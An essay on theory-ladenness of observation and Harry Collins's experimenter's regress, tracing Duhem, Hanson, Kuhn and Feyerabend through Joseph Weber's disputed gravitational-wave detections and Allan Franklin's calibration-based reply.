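# Theory-ladenness and the experimenter's regress in testing new scientific claims, including claims made by AI

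## What does it mean to say that observation depends on theory?

An observation or measurement is theory-laden when it depends on theoretical assumptions. Philosophers and scientists have argued about theory-ladenness for more than a century, because scientists test theories against observations, and a test looks less impartial if the observations themselves depend on some theory. The difficulty is greatest with new claims, when nobody yet has a trusted instrument for the effect in question. The sociologist Harry Collins used such cases to develop an argument called the experimenter's regress. Scientists judge whether an instrument is good by whether it gives the correct result, but they need a good instrument to find out what the correct result is. The same difficulty arises whether a physicist or an AI system makes the claim.

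"Theory" has a broad sense here. It covers general relativity, and it also covers the belief that mercury expands when it gets warm. Suppose a nurse puts a mercury thermometer under a patient's tongue and reads 38.5 °C. All the nurse sees is the end of a silver column next to a mark on the glass. For that to count as the patient's temperature, several other things must hold:

- Mercury expands evenly as it warms, and more than the glass around it.
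- The maker put the marks in the right places.
- The thermometer stayed in the mouth long enough to warm up fully.
- The temperature of the mouth follows that of the rest of the body, which it does not just after a hot drink.

The nurse may never have thought about any of this. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) points out, such a claim would undermine the reading if it were false, whether or not the person using the reading knows about the claim. Each item on the list is an auxiliary assumption, which is anything other than the claim under test that must be true for the test to work.

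### Duhem's argument about failed predictions

The French physicist Pierre Duhem worked out what auxiliary assumptions do to a failed prediction. He first published the argument in 1894, according to Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, twelve years before his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a text from that book, starts from the physiologist Claude Bernard's advice that scientists should leave their theories outside the laboratory door. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether a limb stops moving can at least try to follow it. A physicist cannot, because without theory a physicist has no way to adjust an instrument or interpret a reading. (The physiologist who picks up a thermometer is no better off, and simply trusts the physicist's theories.)

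Duhem's main example concerns polarised light, which vibrates in one direction. F. E. Neumann held that this direction is parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two crossing beams of polarised light should produce alternating bright and dark bands. He ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the vibration's average energy of motion measures the brightness of the light, and that a photographic plate records that brightness accurately. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who measured brightness by the stored energy of the medium instead could accept both Neumann's claim and Wiener's result.

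The logic is simple. Call the claim under test H, the auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, and the predicted observation O. The prediction follows only from all of them together:

(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O

If the predicted observation O does not occur, at least one of the hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but logic alone does not determine which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the location of an illness from symptoms affecting the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each part.

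On Duhem's account, Wiener's verdict against Neumann was as good as Wiener's grounds for trusting everything else in the experiment. Duhem did not conclude that physicists may blame whichever assumption they like. Many such verdicts can be reasonable, though none has the certainty of a proof.

### Hanson, Kuhn and Feyerabend

Duhem's argument is about reasoning from results, but between 1958 and 1965 three philosophers made bolder claims about observation itself. In *Patterns of Discovery* (first published in 1958), Hanson (1965) introduced the word "theory-laden" and asked the reader to imagine two astronomers on a hill at dawn. Johannes Kepler believes that the earth turns and the sun stands still, while Tycho Brahe believes that the sun circles the earth. The same light enters their eyes, and they would draw the same picture. Yet Hanson argued that Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey,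 while Kepler sees the horizon turn away from a stationary sun. He held that their knowledge is part of the seeing, rather than something they use to interpret a neutral disc they have already seen. In the same way, a physicist recognises an X-ray tube where a child sees an odd lamp.

Hanson also granted that in one sense both astronomers see the same thing, a brilliant yellow-white disc. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, thinks this concession removes the puzzle. "See" can refer to the light that reaches a person or to what the person recognises, and Hanson's result seems mysterious only if one confuses the two. This seems right, but it doesn't affect the part of Hanson's point that matters for testing, which is that scientists report what they recognise and have to learn to recognise it.

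Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), applied the idea to whole scientific communities. Each works within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model problems, and what a scientist sees depends partly on "what his previous visual-conceptual experience has taught him to see". *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (Evolving Thoughts, 2011) quotes Kuhn's sentence as an example of how vague the thesis remained. Kuhn added that scientists from rival paradigms have no neutral language for stating what both their theories imply.

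In the most extreme version of this view, Paul Feyerabend held that an observation report gets its meaning from the theory behind it, so "mass" means one thing in Newton's physics and another in Einstein's. Two sufficiently different theories would then share no observation reports. In his words, "each theory will possess its own experience", and no experiment could decide between them.

Norton considers this the most rigorous of the three versions and answers it with an example from the history of physics. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water. He found that the light gained only *v*(1 − 1/*n*²), or about 43 per cent of the water's speed *v*, where *n* is the factor by which still water slows light. Fizeau explained the figure by the ether, a medium that physicists then thought carried light. Einstein later used the same figure as evidence for special relativity,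 which requires no ether. He could do so because *n*, the flow of the water and the shift in the light pattern can all be measured without assuming either theory. Norton uses the term "winding back" for retracing the steps of a measurement until scientists reach a description that neither side disputes. Some theory always remains in that description, and lost records can make the retracing impossible, but the method is enough to refute the claim that rival theories can never share evidence.

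### Four kinds of dependence

These authors meant different things by the claim that observation depends on theory. Theory may affect what people see, what they attend to, what their words mean, and the assumptions built into their instruments. The evidence for these effects differs a good deal.

The classic evidence about seeing comes from an experiment with playing cards. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed cards to 28 students for a second or less. Some were trick cards with the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards. All but one student mistook a trick card for an ordinary one at least once, and even at a full second the students identified only about 90 per cent of the trick cards. Students who had already seen two or three trick cards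 recognised the next one at 84 milliseconds, compared with 360 for students who began with a trick card.

Some students also reported in-between colours, such as purple or "rusty black", which seemed to suggest that expectation had changed the experience itself. But Bruner and Postman had painted their cards by hand and never quite matched the proper red. When Kempen, Hermans and colleagues repeated the experiment with properly printed cards in 1969 (*The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception*), the in-between colours vanished, though the other main results were much the same. They concluded that expectation affects the answers people are inclined to give but not their perception. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications (experiments repeated, exactly or with changes, to check a result), lists a further repeat from 2011 with a mixed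 outcome. Two experiments with 300 participants in *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* point to the opposite effect, since people perceived an object less well when it fitted the scene around it. The card experiments are therefore good evidence that expectation shapes quick reports, but weak evidence that it changes what things look like.

Brewer and Lambert, in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, are more willing to say that theory alters perception, but they find a strong effect only where the thing observed is ambiguous, faint or hard to judge. A theory is unlikely to make someone misread a needle that points clearly to 10. Their examples include N-rays, a supposed form of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Observers detected the rays by judging slight changes in things like an electric spark, and about 100 scientists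 published over 300 papers on them. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory, he disturbed the apparatus so that it could not have produced any rays, but the observers still reported detecting them.

Expectations can also affect timing by hand. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes how Doyen and colleagues repeated a psychology experiment in which words about old age were supposed to make people walk more slowly. Participants slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to, and the experimenters' stopwatch readings matched those expectations even more closely than the objective timings did.

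There is better evidence that theory affects what observers pay attention to. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began to study splashes by lighting falling drops with a flash and drawing the image left in his eye. His drawings showed neat, symmetrical stars, but when he turned to photography in 1894, he found irregular splats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then went back to his old drawings and found lopsided splashes among them. He had seen and recorded these, then set them aside as accidents, which suggests selective attention rather than the distorted vision the story is often used to illustrate. Astronomy has many similar cases. Brewer and Lambert report that one search found 22 observations of Uranus made before its official discovery. In 1978 James Christy noticed a fuzzy bulge on a photograph of Pluto, which turned out to be its moon Charon. He then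 found the bulge on older pictures, many of which he had already examined closely for another purpose. In both cases the records had survived, so astronomers could correct the oversight.

The evidence that observation depends on theory is weakest when it comes to the meaning of words. Joseph Priestley believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that it uses up oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier to test a gas by mixing it with nitric oxide over water and measuring how far the water level changed. Priestley thought the change measured phlogiston and Lavoisier thought it measured oxygen, but they reported the same water levels. Scientists can attach different meanings to a result and still agree on what happened, at least when they can refer to something as plain as a water level.

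Observations made with instruments depend on theory because every instrument works by some process that its users must understand or take on trust. No psychological experiment is needed to show this. A brain scan, for example, starts as radio signals from protons in the body. Software converts the signals into estimates of blood oxygen, and then into estimates of nerve-cell activity, on the assumption that blood near active cells carries more oxygen. The harm done by this dependence varies. Physicists have noticed that published values of physical constants tend to cluster for some years, jump by far more than the stated errors allow, and then cluster again. Brewer and Lambert report the explanation that experimenters keep looking for errors until their value roughly agrees with the accepted one.

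### From data to phenomena

In 1988 the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward argued that scientists rarely compare theories directly with observations, although much of the older debate had assumed that they do. Someone measuring the melting point of lead takes many readings, which differ slightly. These readings are data, from which scientists infer a phenomenon, the stable fact that lead melts at about 327.5 °C. A theory of metals might explain that phenomenon, but no theory explains why one particular reading came out a little high. Data can also reflect causes unrelated to the phenomenon, as when Bernard Katz's equipment for recording electrical activity in nerves picked up his teacher's heavy footsteps on the stairs outside.

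To get from data to a phenomenon, scientists throw out stray values, average the rest and estimate the error. Each step rests on assumptions about what caused the readings, so a good deal of theory enters well after the observations are made. Scientists can misuse theory at this stage. While measuring the charge of the electron in 1912, Robert Millikan wrote "Publish" beside the data from one oil drop. He then calculated the charge, found it out of line with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or a reason for leaving it out.

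Philosophers now mostly treat theory-ladenness as normal, and often as useful. A number in a notebook has no bearing on any theory until someone can say what it measures. Geophysicists have used Babylonian eclipse records, kept for astrological purposes, to study why the day is getting longer. They could use the tablets this way only because they had the background knowledge to interpret them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998) adds that the theory behind an observation need not be the theory under test. For example, a doctor who takes a patient's temperature with a mercury thermometer relies on the physics of mercury, which doesn't depend on any theory of what is making the patient ill.

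Scientists can also check some of their assumptions, for example by calibrating an instrument, which means checking it against an input whose value is already known. Nineteenth-century astronomers needed to calibrate themselves, because careful observers could differ by as much as a second when timing stars as they crossed a telescope's view. Norton describes a device from 1887 that showed observers artificial stars with known crossing times, so that astronomers could measure each person's error and correct for it. The correction relied on another auxiliary assumption, that people react to real stars as they do to artificial ones.

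Replication has its limits too. In 1926 Dayton Miller repeated a famous experiment that had found no sign of the earth's motion through the ether, and reported a positive result. Both sides agreed on what Miller claimed to have seen, and that it would count against Einstein's theory if correct. But Einstein suspected that uneven temperatures in the apparatus had produced the result. The disagreement had moved from the theory to an auxiliary assumption about the apparatus, much as Duhem would have expected.

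Observers are sometimes badly placed to find the fault in their own observations. Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes, which would show that certain elements break up under bombardment. They reported flashes where Ernest Rutherford's laboratory saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited and, without telling the assistants, switched between normal conditions and an arrangement in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Watching more carefully would not have helped them find the error. Chadwick had to know the apparatus well enough to block the particles, but he did not first have to settle whether the elements break up. The case leaves open when dependence on theory spoils a test and who is able to notice that it has.

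## What is the experimenter's regress, and how did Weber's gravitational-wave claims show it?

Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants were mistaken by stopping the particles from reaching their screen. Nobody can block gravitational waves in this way, because they pass through the whole earth almost unweakened. These waves are travelling distortions in the shape of space. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, led physicists to expect them whenever large masses accelerate violently, such as when a star collapses. Physicists also expected the waves to be so weak on arrival that nobody seriously tried to detect them before the late 1950s. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland then tried, and by 1969 he believed he had succeeded. Collins developed the experimenter's regress largely from the dispute that followed.

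### Weber's bars and what he reported

Weber's detector was a solid aluminium cylinder weighing about one and a half tons. The American Physical Society's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* describes how it worked. A passing wave would stretch and squeeze the bar very slightly, setting it ringing at its natural frequency of about 1,660 cycles a second. Crystals fixed around the bar's middle would turn the ringing into an electrical signal. Weber hung the bar on steel wire and carefully protected it from vibration and electrical disturbances.

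Weber could not shield the bar from its own heat. The atoms in a bar at room temperature constantly move, which makes its ends shift by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ centimetres, roughly a tenth of the width of a proton. Logan (1973), in *Gravitational waves*, a progress report on the field, notes that Weber's 1969 signals had about as much energy as this heat motion. With only one bar, Weber could not have told a weak wave from a chance surge of heat motion.

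So he used two bars, one in Maryland and one at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away. The heat motion in each bar is independent of the other, but a gravitational wave would reach both at almost the same moment. Weber therefore looked for coincidences, jumps in both records within about half a second of each other. Some coincidences happen by chance, and he later estimated how many by delaying one record and comparing the two again. This was a rough substitute for blocking the waves, because with a long enough delay only chance can line the jumps up. He found far more coincidences without the delay than with it.

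A coincidence shows at most that both bars responded to a common cause. Weber looked for other causes, including earthquakes, electrical storms, solar flares, surges in the power grid and television broadcasts, but found none that matched the coincidences. Logan still thought a disturbance in the Maryland room where Weber recorded both signals might have produced a false coincidence, since the Argonne data travelled there by telephone line.

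In 1967 Weber reported ten events and wrote only that he could not completely rule out gravitational waves. In 1969 he reported 17 coincidences between Maryland and Argonne and called them consistent with gravitational waves. Logan found a serious error in the statistics, but a correct calculation still left more coincidences than chance would explain.

Weber's most exciting announcement came in 1970, when he reported 311 coincidences over seven months. He had sorted them by sidereal time, which follows the earth's rotation relative to the stars and gains about four minutes a day on an ordinary clock. They bunched around the two times in each sidereal day when the bars were best placed to receive waves from the centre of the galaxy. A disturbance caused by people's daily routines should have followed the ordinary clock, but the pattern vanished when Weber sorted the coincidences by clock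 time. Franklin and Collins (2016) report in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* that James Levine, who helped to build a rival detector at IBM, later wrote that this pattern was the main reason he and others decided to repeat the experiment. The sidereal pattern later disappeared, according to Franklin (2010) in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*.

The main difficulty was that Weber reported too many detections. Franklin puts the rate at about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity calculations. Weber worked out that a source at the centre of the galaxy, radiating equally in all directions, would have to turn 1,000 times the mass of the sun into gravitational waves every year. Three astrophysicists argued that a loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have other visible effects on the galaxy, and astronomers saw none. The source might have been closer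 or short-lived, or it might have sent out its waves in a narrow beam, but Logan knew of no satisfactory model of that kind.

Trusting either the calculations or the bars therefore gave a physicist reason to doubt the other. William Fairbank of Stanford told Collins in a 1972 interview, which appears in Cardiff University's *Webquote*, that he thought either there was something startlingly new about gravitational waves or Weber was seeing something else. Fairbank responded by planning a much more sensitive detector.

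### The attempts to repeat the experiment

Others built detectors much like Weber's. Logan described the early results from several groups in March 1973:

| Group | Main difference from Weber's detectors | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald Drever, Glasgow | Two bars with a third of the mass | No correlation in six months, but one unusual simultaneous event |
| Tony Tyson, Bell Laboratories | One larger bar, tuned to 710 cycles a second | Nothing in six weeks |
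| Vladimir Braginskii, Moscow | Two similar bars with a different way of sensing movement | About 30 "suspicious places" in 20 days, all rejected |
| Richard Garwin and James Levine, IBM | One bar with a tenth of the mass | Nothing in a few days |
| Hans Billing, Munich, working with a group in Frascati | Almost none | Nothing in a few days |

None of them found Weber's signal, though some had to decide how to interpret odd readings. Braginskii's group discarded its near-coincidences partly because the pulses at the two sites had very different shapes. Drever had one event that met his criteria, but no other group was running a detector at that moment for comparison. These decisions seem sensible, but they show that a null result in this field depended partly on a judgement about which readings to ignore.

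Weber did not accept that anyone had tested his claim. In January 1973 he gave Logan a statement saying that nobody had repeated the Maryland–Argonne experiment with equally good equipment and data processing. The others had used smaller bars, noisier electronics or different methods of analysis. The table shows that most of the detectors did differ from his, and any difference might explain a failure to reproduce his results.

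The obvious reply was to compare the detectors' sensitivity. Three of the groups had separately calculated from Weber's published figures that his bars were at least ten times less sensitive than he said. If so, their own results already counted heavily against him. But Logan warned that such estimates may depend strongly on the kind of signal assumed. A bar might respond well to a sudden jolt and poorly to a longer push. Physicists therefore needed to know something about the waves before they could tell which detector was better at picking them up.

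By 1975, six attempts to replicate Weber's results had failed, and Weber criticised all six. Feiten reports in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a commentary on Collins's chapter about the case, that other physicists who thought Weber was wrong also criticised five of them. Weber's opponents rejected his claim but did not agree that one another's experiments were sound.

### What the physicists told Collins

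Collins began his interviews in 1972, when he was a graduate student. In *Contribution to LIGO Newsletter, February, 1999*, Collins (1999) recalls driving across North America and speaking to everyone in the United States who was then working on bar detectors. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) counts eight interviews in Britain and America in 1972 and 14 more in Europe and America in 1975 and 1976.

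It mattered to Collins that in 1972 nobody knew how the dispute over Weber would end, so the physicists could not justify their opinions by pointing to the outcome. Philosophers usually study knowledge that scientists have already accepted. In *The Seven Sexes*, Collins (1975) compares this to studying ships in bottles after the glue has dried, when it is hard to imagine how the ship got in, or that it was ever outside.

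He found that they disagreed about which experiments were competent, and that they often judged an experiment by what they knew of the people behind it. Feiten reproduces the list of reasons from the chapter:

- past experience of working with the experimenter, and trust in their ability and honesty
- the experimenter's personality and intelligence
- a reputation for running a huge laboratory
- whether the experimenter worked in industry or at a university
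- a history of failures
- inside information
- the style and presentation of the results
- the experimenter's psychological approach to the work
- the size and prestige of their university
- how well connected they were
- their nationality.

At least one of the physicists was uneasy about this. He told Collins, "You see, all this has very little to do with science," then admitted that he could not pick Weber's experiment apart as carefully as he would have liked.

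Several of the reasons Collins called non-scientific are indirect ways of estimating an experimenter's skill. Someone who has spent a year in a laboratory with a colleague has seen how carefully that colleague checks a circuit, which readers can't learn from a published paper. A record of failed experiments is also relevant to whether the next one will work. Other reasons, nationality above all, are hard to defend.

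Collins concluded from the interviews that no set of scientific criteria could establish whether a finding in this field was valid. Feiten objects that this does not follow. Physicists might use personal criteria even when better ones exist, because personal criteria are quicker or because they lack the time to examine every rival's apparatus. The interviews are good evidence of how the physicists formed their opinions. To show that the physicists had no better criteria, Collins needed a further argument about skill, which he took from an earlier study of lasers.

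### The laser that could burn concrete

The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A laboratory in Quebec built the first one, and in *The TEA Set* (1974) Collins studied how physicists elsewhere learned to copy it. British scientists who worked only from written sources almost never succeeded. Some thought they had finished a laser, but it did not work. Those who succeeded had spent considerable time talking with somebody who already had a working laser, though this did not guarantee success.

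One cause of failure was the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that the laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, so it had too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) and the laser did not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could do this without knowing why it mattered.

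This is an example of tacit knowledge, the skill needed for an experiment but not, or not able to be, written down. Once someone has noticed the problem with the wire, they can add it to the instructions, but the builders did not know in advance which details to mention, and there might always be others. Franklin and Collins mention that even Harrison, a laser builder who had worked with such lasers before and knew experts in the field, had great trouble getting two new ones to work.

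But Harrison always knew whether he had succeeded, because a working TEA laser produces an infrared beam strong enough to vaporise concrete. If the concrete smoked, the builder had the necessary skill, even if nobody could say what that skill consisted of. A builder could keep working on the laser until it passed this test, and nobody had to inspect the wiring or ask about the builder's reputation.

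Weber's rivals had no equivalent of the concrete to show whether their detectors worked. When Tyson's bar recorded nothing for six weeks, it might have been a good detector with no waves to detect, or it might have had a fault like the overlong wire. Weber made this point himself when Collins interviewed him in 1975. He could not recall a complex experiment of his that had worked well when he first turned it on. He said that getting one to work took somebody dedicated enough to keep trying, and that physicists were by then unlikely to go to such trouble to confirm his results.

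His complaint is convenient for him, since it would excuse any number of failures, but it would also have been reasonable advice for someone building a TEA laser.

### The argument step by step

Collins had already made the argument in *The Seven Sexes*, and he gave it the name "experimenter's regress" ten years later, in *Changing Order* (1985). Applied to gravitational waves, it has four premises:

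1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the earth, physicists need results from a good detector.
2. Building and running a good detector takes tacit knowledge, so physicists cannot establish that a detector is good by checking it against written instructions.
3. Apart from such a check, the only reliable sign of a good detector is that it produces the correct result.
4. The correct result depends on whether detectable gravitational waves reach the earth, which is the question in dispute.

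Physicists need a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves are there, but they cannot establish that a detector is good until they know whether the waves are there. Repeating the experiment therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself.

The regress arises mainly because building a gravitational-wave detector takes tacit knowledge that no recipe fully captures. If a complete recipe existed, a physicist could follow it, ask a colleague to confirm every step, and declare the detector good before switching it on. The result would then be informative whether or not the detector found waves. Without such a recipe, two physicists can agree that a bar matches the published description and still disagree about whether its builder has done the job properly.

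Collins's argument goes further than Duhem's. Scientists who blame an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction may be able to check that assumption separately. In every bar experiment, one auxiliary assumption was that the experimenters had built and run the detector well. Collins claims that physicists had no separate way to check this, because they would have judged it by the result they were trying to interpret.

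The regress arises only when the skill an experiment requires is hard to specify and the correct result is unknown. That combination is common in new areas of research, where replication matters most. Science teachers don't face the regress when a pupil measures the boiling point of water as 60 °C, because they know the right answer and can tell that the pupil made a mistake. The laser builders didn't face it either, although their work required at least as much tacit knowledge.

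The easiest claim to attack is that only a detector's results can show whether it is good. Theory is one possible alternative. Physicists who trusted general relativity and the standard picture of the galaxy could say that bars as insensitive as Weber's should detect nothing, so a bar that kept finding signals must be faulty. Many probably did reason this way, and given how well supported the theory was, it was sensible to bet against Weber. But anyone who judges detectors by the expected answer can never learn from a detector that the expected answer is wrong. Another alternative is to calibrate the bar with a surrogate signal, a known input that stands in for the wave. Several of Weber's critics did this, and whether it broke the circle has been the main dispute between Collins and his opponents ever since.

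### How the dispute ended

By about 1975, almost no one except Weber believed that he had detected gravitational waves. In *Son of Seven Sexes*, Collins (1981) set out to explain what had settled the matter if replication could not.

Collins thought the negative results were ambiguous, because a null result might mean either that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked the skill to find them. The physicists who obtained these results at first wrote as if they knew this. Garwin was the first to publish without hedging, and others then seemed to follow. Collins concluded that Garwin's presentation turned what many physicists saw as a minor technical contribution into a decisive result.

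*Changing Order* refers to Garwin only as "scientist Q". The interviews that Feiten quotes show that Garwin's group had thought about how to present its work. A member of the group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting that they had looked and found nothing "would have just sunk without trace". Another remark was that the work was no longer physics by then, and that the aim was to publish a firm enough result in a reputable journal to try to end the matter.

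In a December 1974 letter, printed in Physics Today as *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, Garwin wrote that Weber's group had published "no credible evidence at all" of gravitational waves. Weber replied that Garwin's first bar had only a tenth of the mass of Weber's smallest working detector, and that the two IBM bars appeared to be the least sensitive of nine then operating. For Weber, the question was whether physicists could have more confidence in Garwin's null result than in his own positive one. The exchange is a clear example of the pattern Collins described, in which scientists use their results to rank each other's detectors.

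The same exchange also shows why Collins's account is hard to prove. Garwin's letter was forceful, but most of it listed specific errors that he and others claimed to have found in Weber's data and analysis. A physicist who gave up on Weber after reading it might have responded to the errors, the tone or both. Allan Franklin, who has argued with Collins about the case for decades, relied mainly on published papers and concluded that the negative results made a rational case against Weber. The interviews establish that Garwin's group wanted to end the dispute, but not how much longer it would have lasted without him.

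Collins also argued that the dispute could have ended differently. He listed eight ways to explain why one detector might respond when another did not, such as the material of the bar or the length of the pulses, and four ways to explain the surprising strength of the waves. Each would have preserved Weber's results but required a new belief about gravitational waves. Deciding whose experiment was competent therefore also meant deciding what gravitational waves are like. If Weber's bar and Tyson's were both good, for instance, the waves must be present at 1,660 cycles a second and absent at 710.

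Some of these defences were weaker than they may appear. Weber had also run an aluminium disc that was sensitive at 1,030 cycles a second, and it recorded events at least as often as his bars did. Logan took this as a reason to expect waves of similar strength at 710. Weber could still have insisted that the waves stopped somewhere between the two frequencies, but his own data had made this harder to believe. Physicists can always save a claim by adding assumptions, but evidence can make those assumptions less plausible, regardless of anybody's reputation.

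Physicists in Munich and Frascati set out to copy Weber's experiment as closely as possible. In his reply to Garwin, Weber counted them as the only others to have seen a significant number of coincidences. Peter Kafka, who worked with the Munich experimenters, disagreed. In their final report, published in 1978 and quoted by Franklin, he and a colleague reported not "the slightest hint" of anything acting on both detectors at once. Kafka thought the answer had been obvious for a long time by then, but he published partly because the other replications had all departed from Weber's design in some way.

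Weber kept defending his results until he died in 2000, but other physicists had stopped responding. He published a detailed defence in 1976, and Franklin found no attempt to rebut it. Twenty years later, Weber claimed in a paper that his old signals were linked to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that he was the only one who had read it.

### What Collins does and does not claim

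Collins says Franklin wrongly took him to argue that replication is impossible and that Weber's critics behaved irrationally. Physicists did replicate the TEA laser, and Collins explained how. Weber's critics had to decide whom to believe before anyone could prove who was right, and relying on judgement in that position is not irrational. He claims that the data alone did not force the decision, because physicists also had to agree on which experiments were competent, and that they reached this agreement partly by persuading one another.

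Collins has changed his view of what the regress means for reality. In the abstract of *The seven sexes* (1975), he wrote that the physicists were negotiating the rules of replication, "and hence the nature of the phenomenon under investigation". Looking back in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018), he says he thought at the time that he was proving the physical world was a "social construct". By 1981 he had decided that nobody could prove this. He could show only that data do not settle a question in the short term, as long as some scientists are willing to argue for another interpretation.

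Collins replaced the earlier view with what he calls methodological relativism, which is a rule for sociological research and not a claim about whether gravitational waves exist. Under this rule, a sociologist who asks why physicists rejected Weber's results may not answer "because the results were wrong". His reason is practical. That answer is always available, so a sociologist who allows it will be tempted to stop before finding out how the physicists made up their minds. Collins applies the rule only when working as a sociologist, and was himself convinced within days that the signal detected in September 2015 was real.

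The rule makes sense for Collins's purpose. In 1973 the physicists could not look up the answer either, so an explanation that relies on it ignores their situation. But the rule also limits what his studies can establish. Someone who refuses from the start to consider the absence of waves as a cause cannot conclude that it played no part in changing the physicists' minds. If the waves Weber reported did not exist, that would help to explain why six groups failed to find them, however skilfully Garwin presented his case. Collins accepts a version of this point, writing that we do not know whether nature forces scientists towards the same conclusions in the long run.

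## Did calibration and error-checking break the regress in Weber's case?

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of physics, thinks Weber's critics could give good reasons for rejecting his results without knowing in advance whether detectable gravitational waves reach the earth. Collins's argument depends on the premise that only a detector's results can show whether the detector is good. Franklin denies this and lists other ways to find out.

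### Franklin's strategies

The list starts from the philosopher Ian Hacking's question of how anyone knows that what they see through a microscope is really there. Franklin gives Hacking's two answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998). One is that biologists intervene by injecting fluid into a cell or staining it, expecting its shape or colour to change. If the image changes as expected, they have more reason to trust both the microscope and the image.

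Hacking's other answer is an argument from coincidence. Biologists see the same pattern of small dense bodies in cells through ordinary, fluorescence, electron and acoustic microscopes. These instruments work by different physical processes and tend to go wrong in different ways, so it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if they all produced the same false pattern. Franklin grants the objection that we know the microscopes are different only through theory, but thinks the argument survives. That seems right, because a biologist can doubt the dense bodies without doubting the physics of light.

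Often, though, scientists have only one kind of instrument, or cannot intervene in what they are studying. Franklin therefore added other strategies. Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, gives a recent version of his list, which has eight besides Hacking's two:

- Calibrate the instrument. A new spectrometer should reproduce the known spectrum of hydrogen before anyone trusts its reading of an unknown substance.
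- Look for a distortion that ought to be there. If chemists have to put a sample in oil, the oil's spectrum should show up on top of the sample's.
- Rule out other explanations. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings first excluded faulty transmission, lightning, dust and the planet's surroundings.
- Use the pattern of the results. Galileo's crude telescope might have produced false spots of light near Jupiter, but hardly spots that went into eclipse and obeyed Kepler's third law.
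- Explain the result with a theory that has other support. Two experiments put the mass of a particle called the W boson at about 81 and 80 GeV (a unit of particle mass), and theory had predicted 82.
- Use an instrument whose own theory has strong support, such as an electron microscope.
- Use statistics. In the 1960s particle physicists began to demand a bump of four standard deviations on a graph, instead of three, before they announced a new particle. (A standard deviation measures the usual size of chance variation.) They were drawing so many graphs each year that chance alone would probably produce some bumps of three.
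- Analyse the data "blind", by fixing the rules for selecting data independently of the final result.

Physicists use as many of these strategies as they conveniently can, but Franklin doesn't offer them as rules, and no combination guarantees a correct result. Some can mislead. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in a magnetic measurement on the electron once it gave 1, the value their theory predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value.

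Boyd thinks researchers must always show that they have calibrated their instruments, understand them well enough for the purpose, and have dealt with plausible sources of error. Boyd considers blind analysis and independent confirmation desirable, and intervention optional. If Boyd is right, a new detector that nobody can calibrate fails an essential requirement, and Collins said that gravitational-wave detectors were in this position.

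### Pushing the bar

Physicists could not send a gravitational wave of known strength through a bar, but they could give the bar a small push of known energy. Tyson (1974), in *Detection of Gravitational Radiation*, describes how his group at Bell Laboratories did this with a group at the University of Rochester. Over 16 days they put 90 artificial pulses into their two bars, always with a two-second delay between one bar and the other. When they compared the two records with one shifted by two seconds, the pulses stood out as a peak of ten standard deviations. There was no peak at zero shift, where a gravitational wave would have appeared.

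This design is neat because a single graph shows both that the pair of detectors was working and that it had found nothing. The groups also measured how many pulses they missed. At one pulse strength, the Rochester bar detected 23 per cent of pulses when the timing had to be right to within 0.05 seconds, and about 90 per cent when it had to be right to within 0.3 seconds. The better bar detected only about 1 per cent of the weakest pulses. The experiment was therefore a poor test for very weak waves, but Weber claimed to detect strong ones.

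According to Franklin, Weber's critics could all detect pulses of this kind, but Weber could not, and neither could the critics when they analysed their data his way. The problem therefore lay more in Weber's analysis than in his detector.

The bar's vibration can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper, with coordinates *x* and *y*. The point's distance from the centre is the size of the vibration, and its direction is the phase, the stage the vibration has reached in its cycle. Heat makes the point wander slowly, while a sudden push makes it jump. The critics analysed the data with what they called a linear method, which measures the length of the jump in any direction, (Δ*x*)² + (Δ*y*)². Weber preferred a nonlinear method, which measures the change in the bar's energy, Δ(*x*² + *y*²). A sideways jump changes the phase but hardly changes the energy, so Weber's method would miss it.

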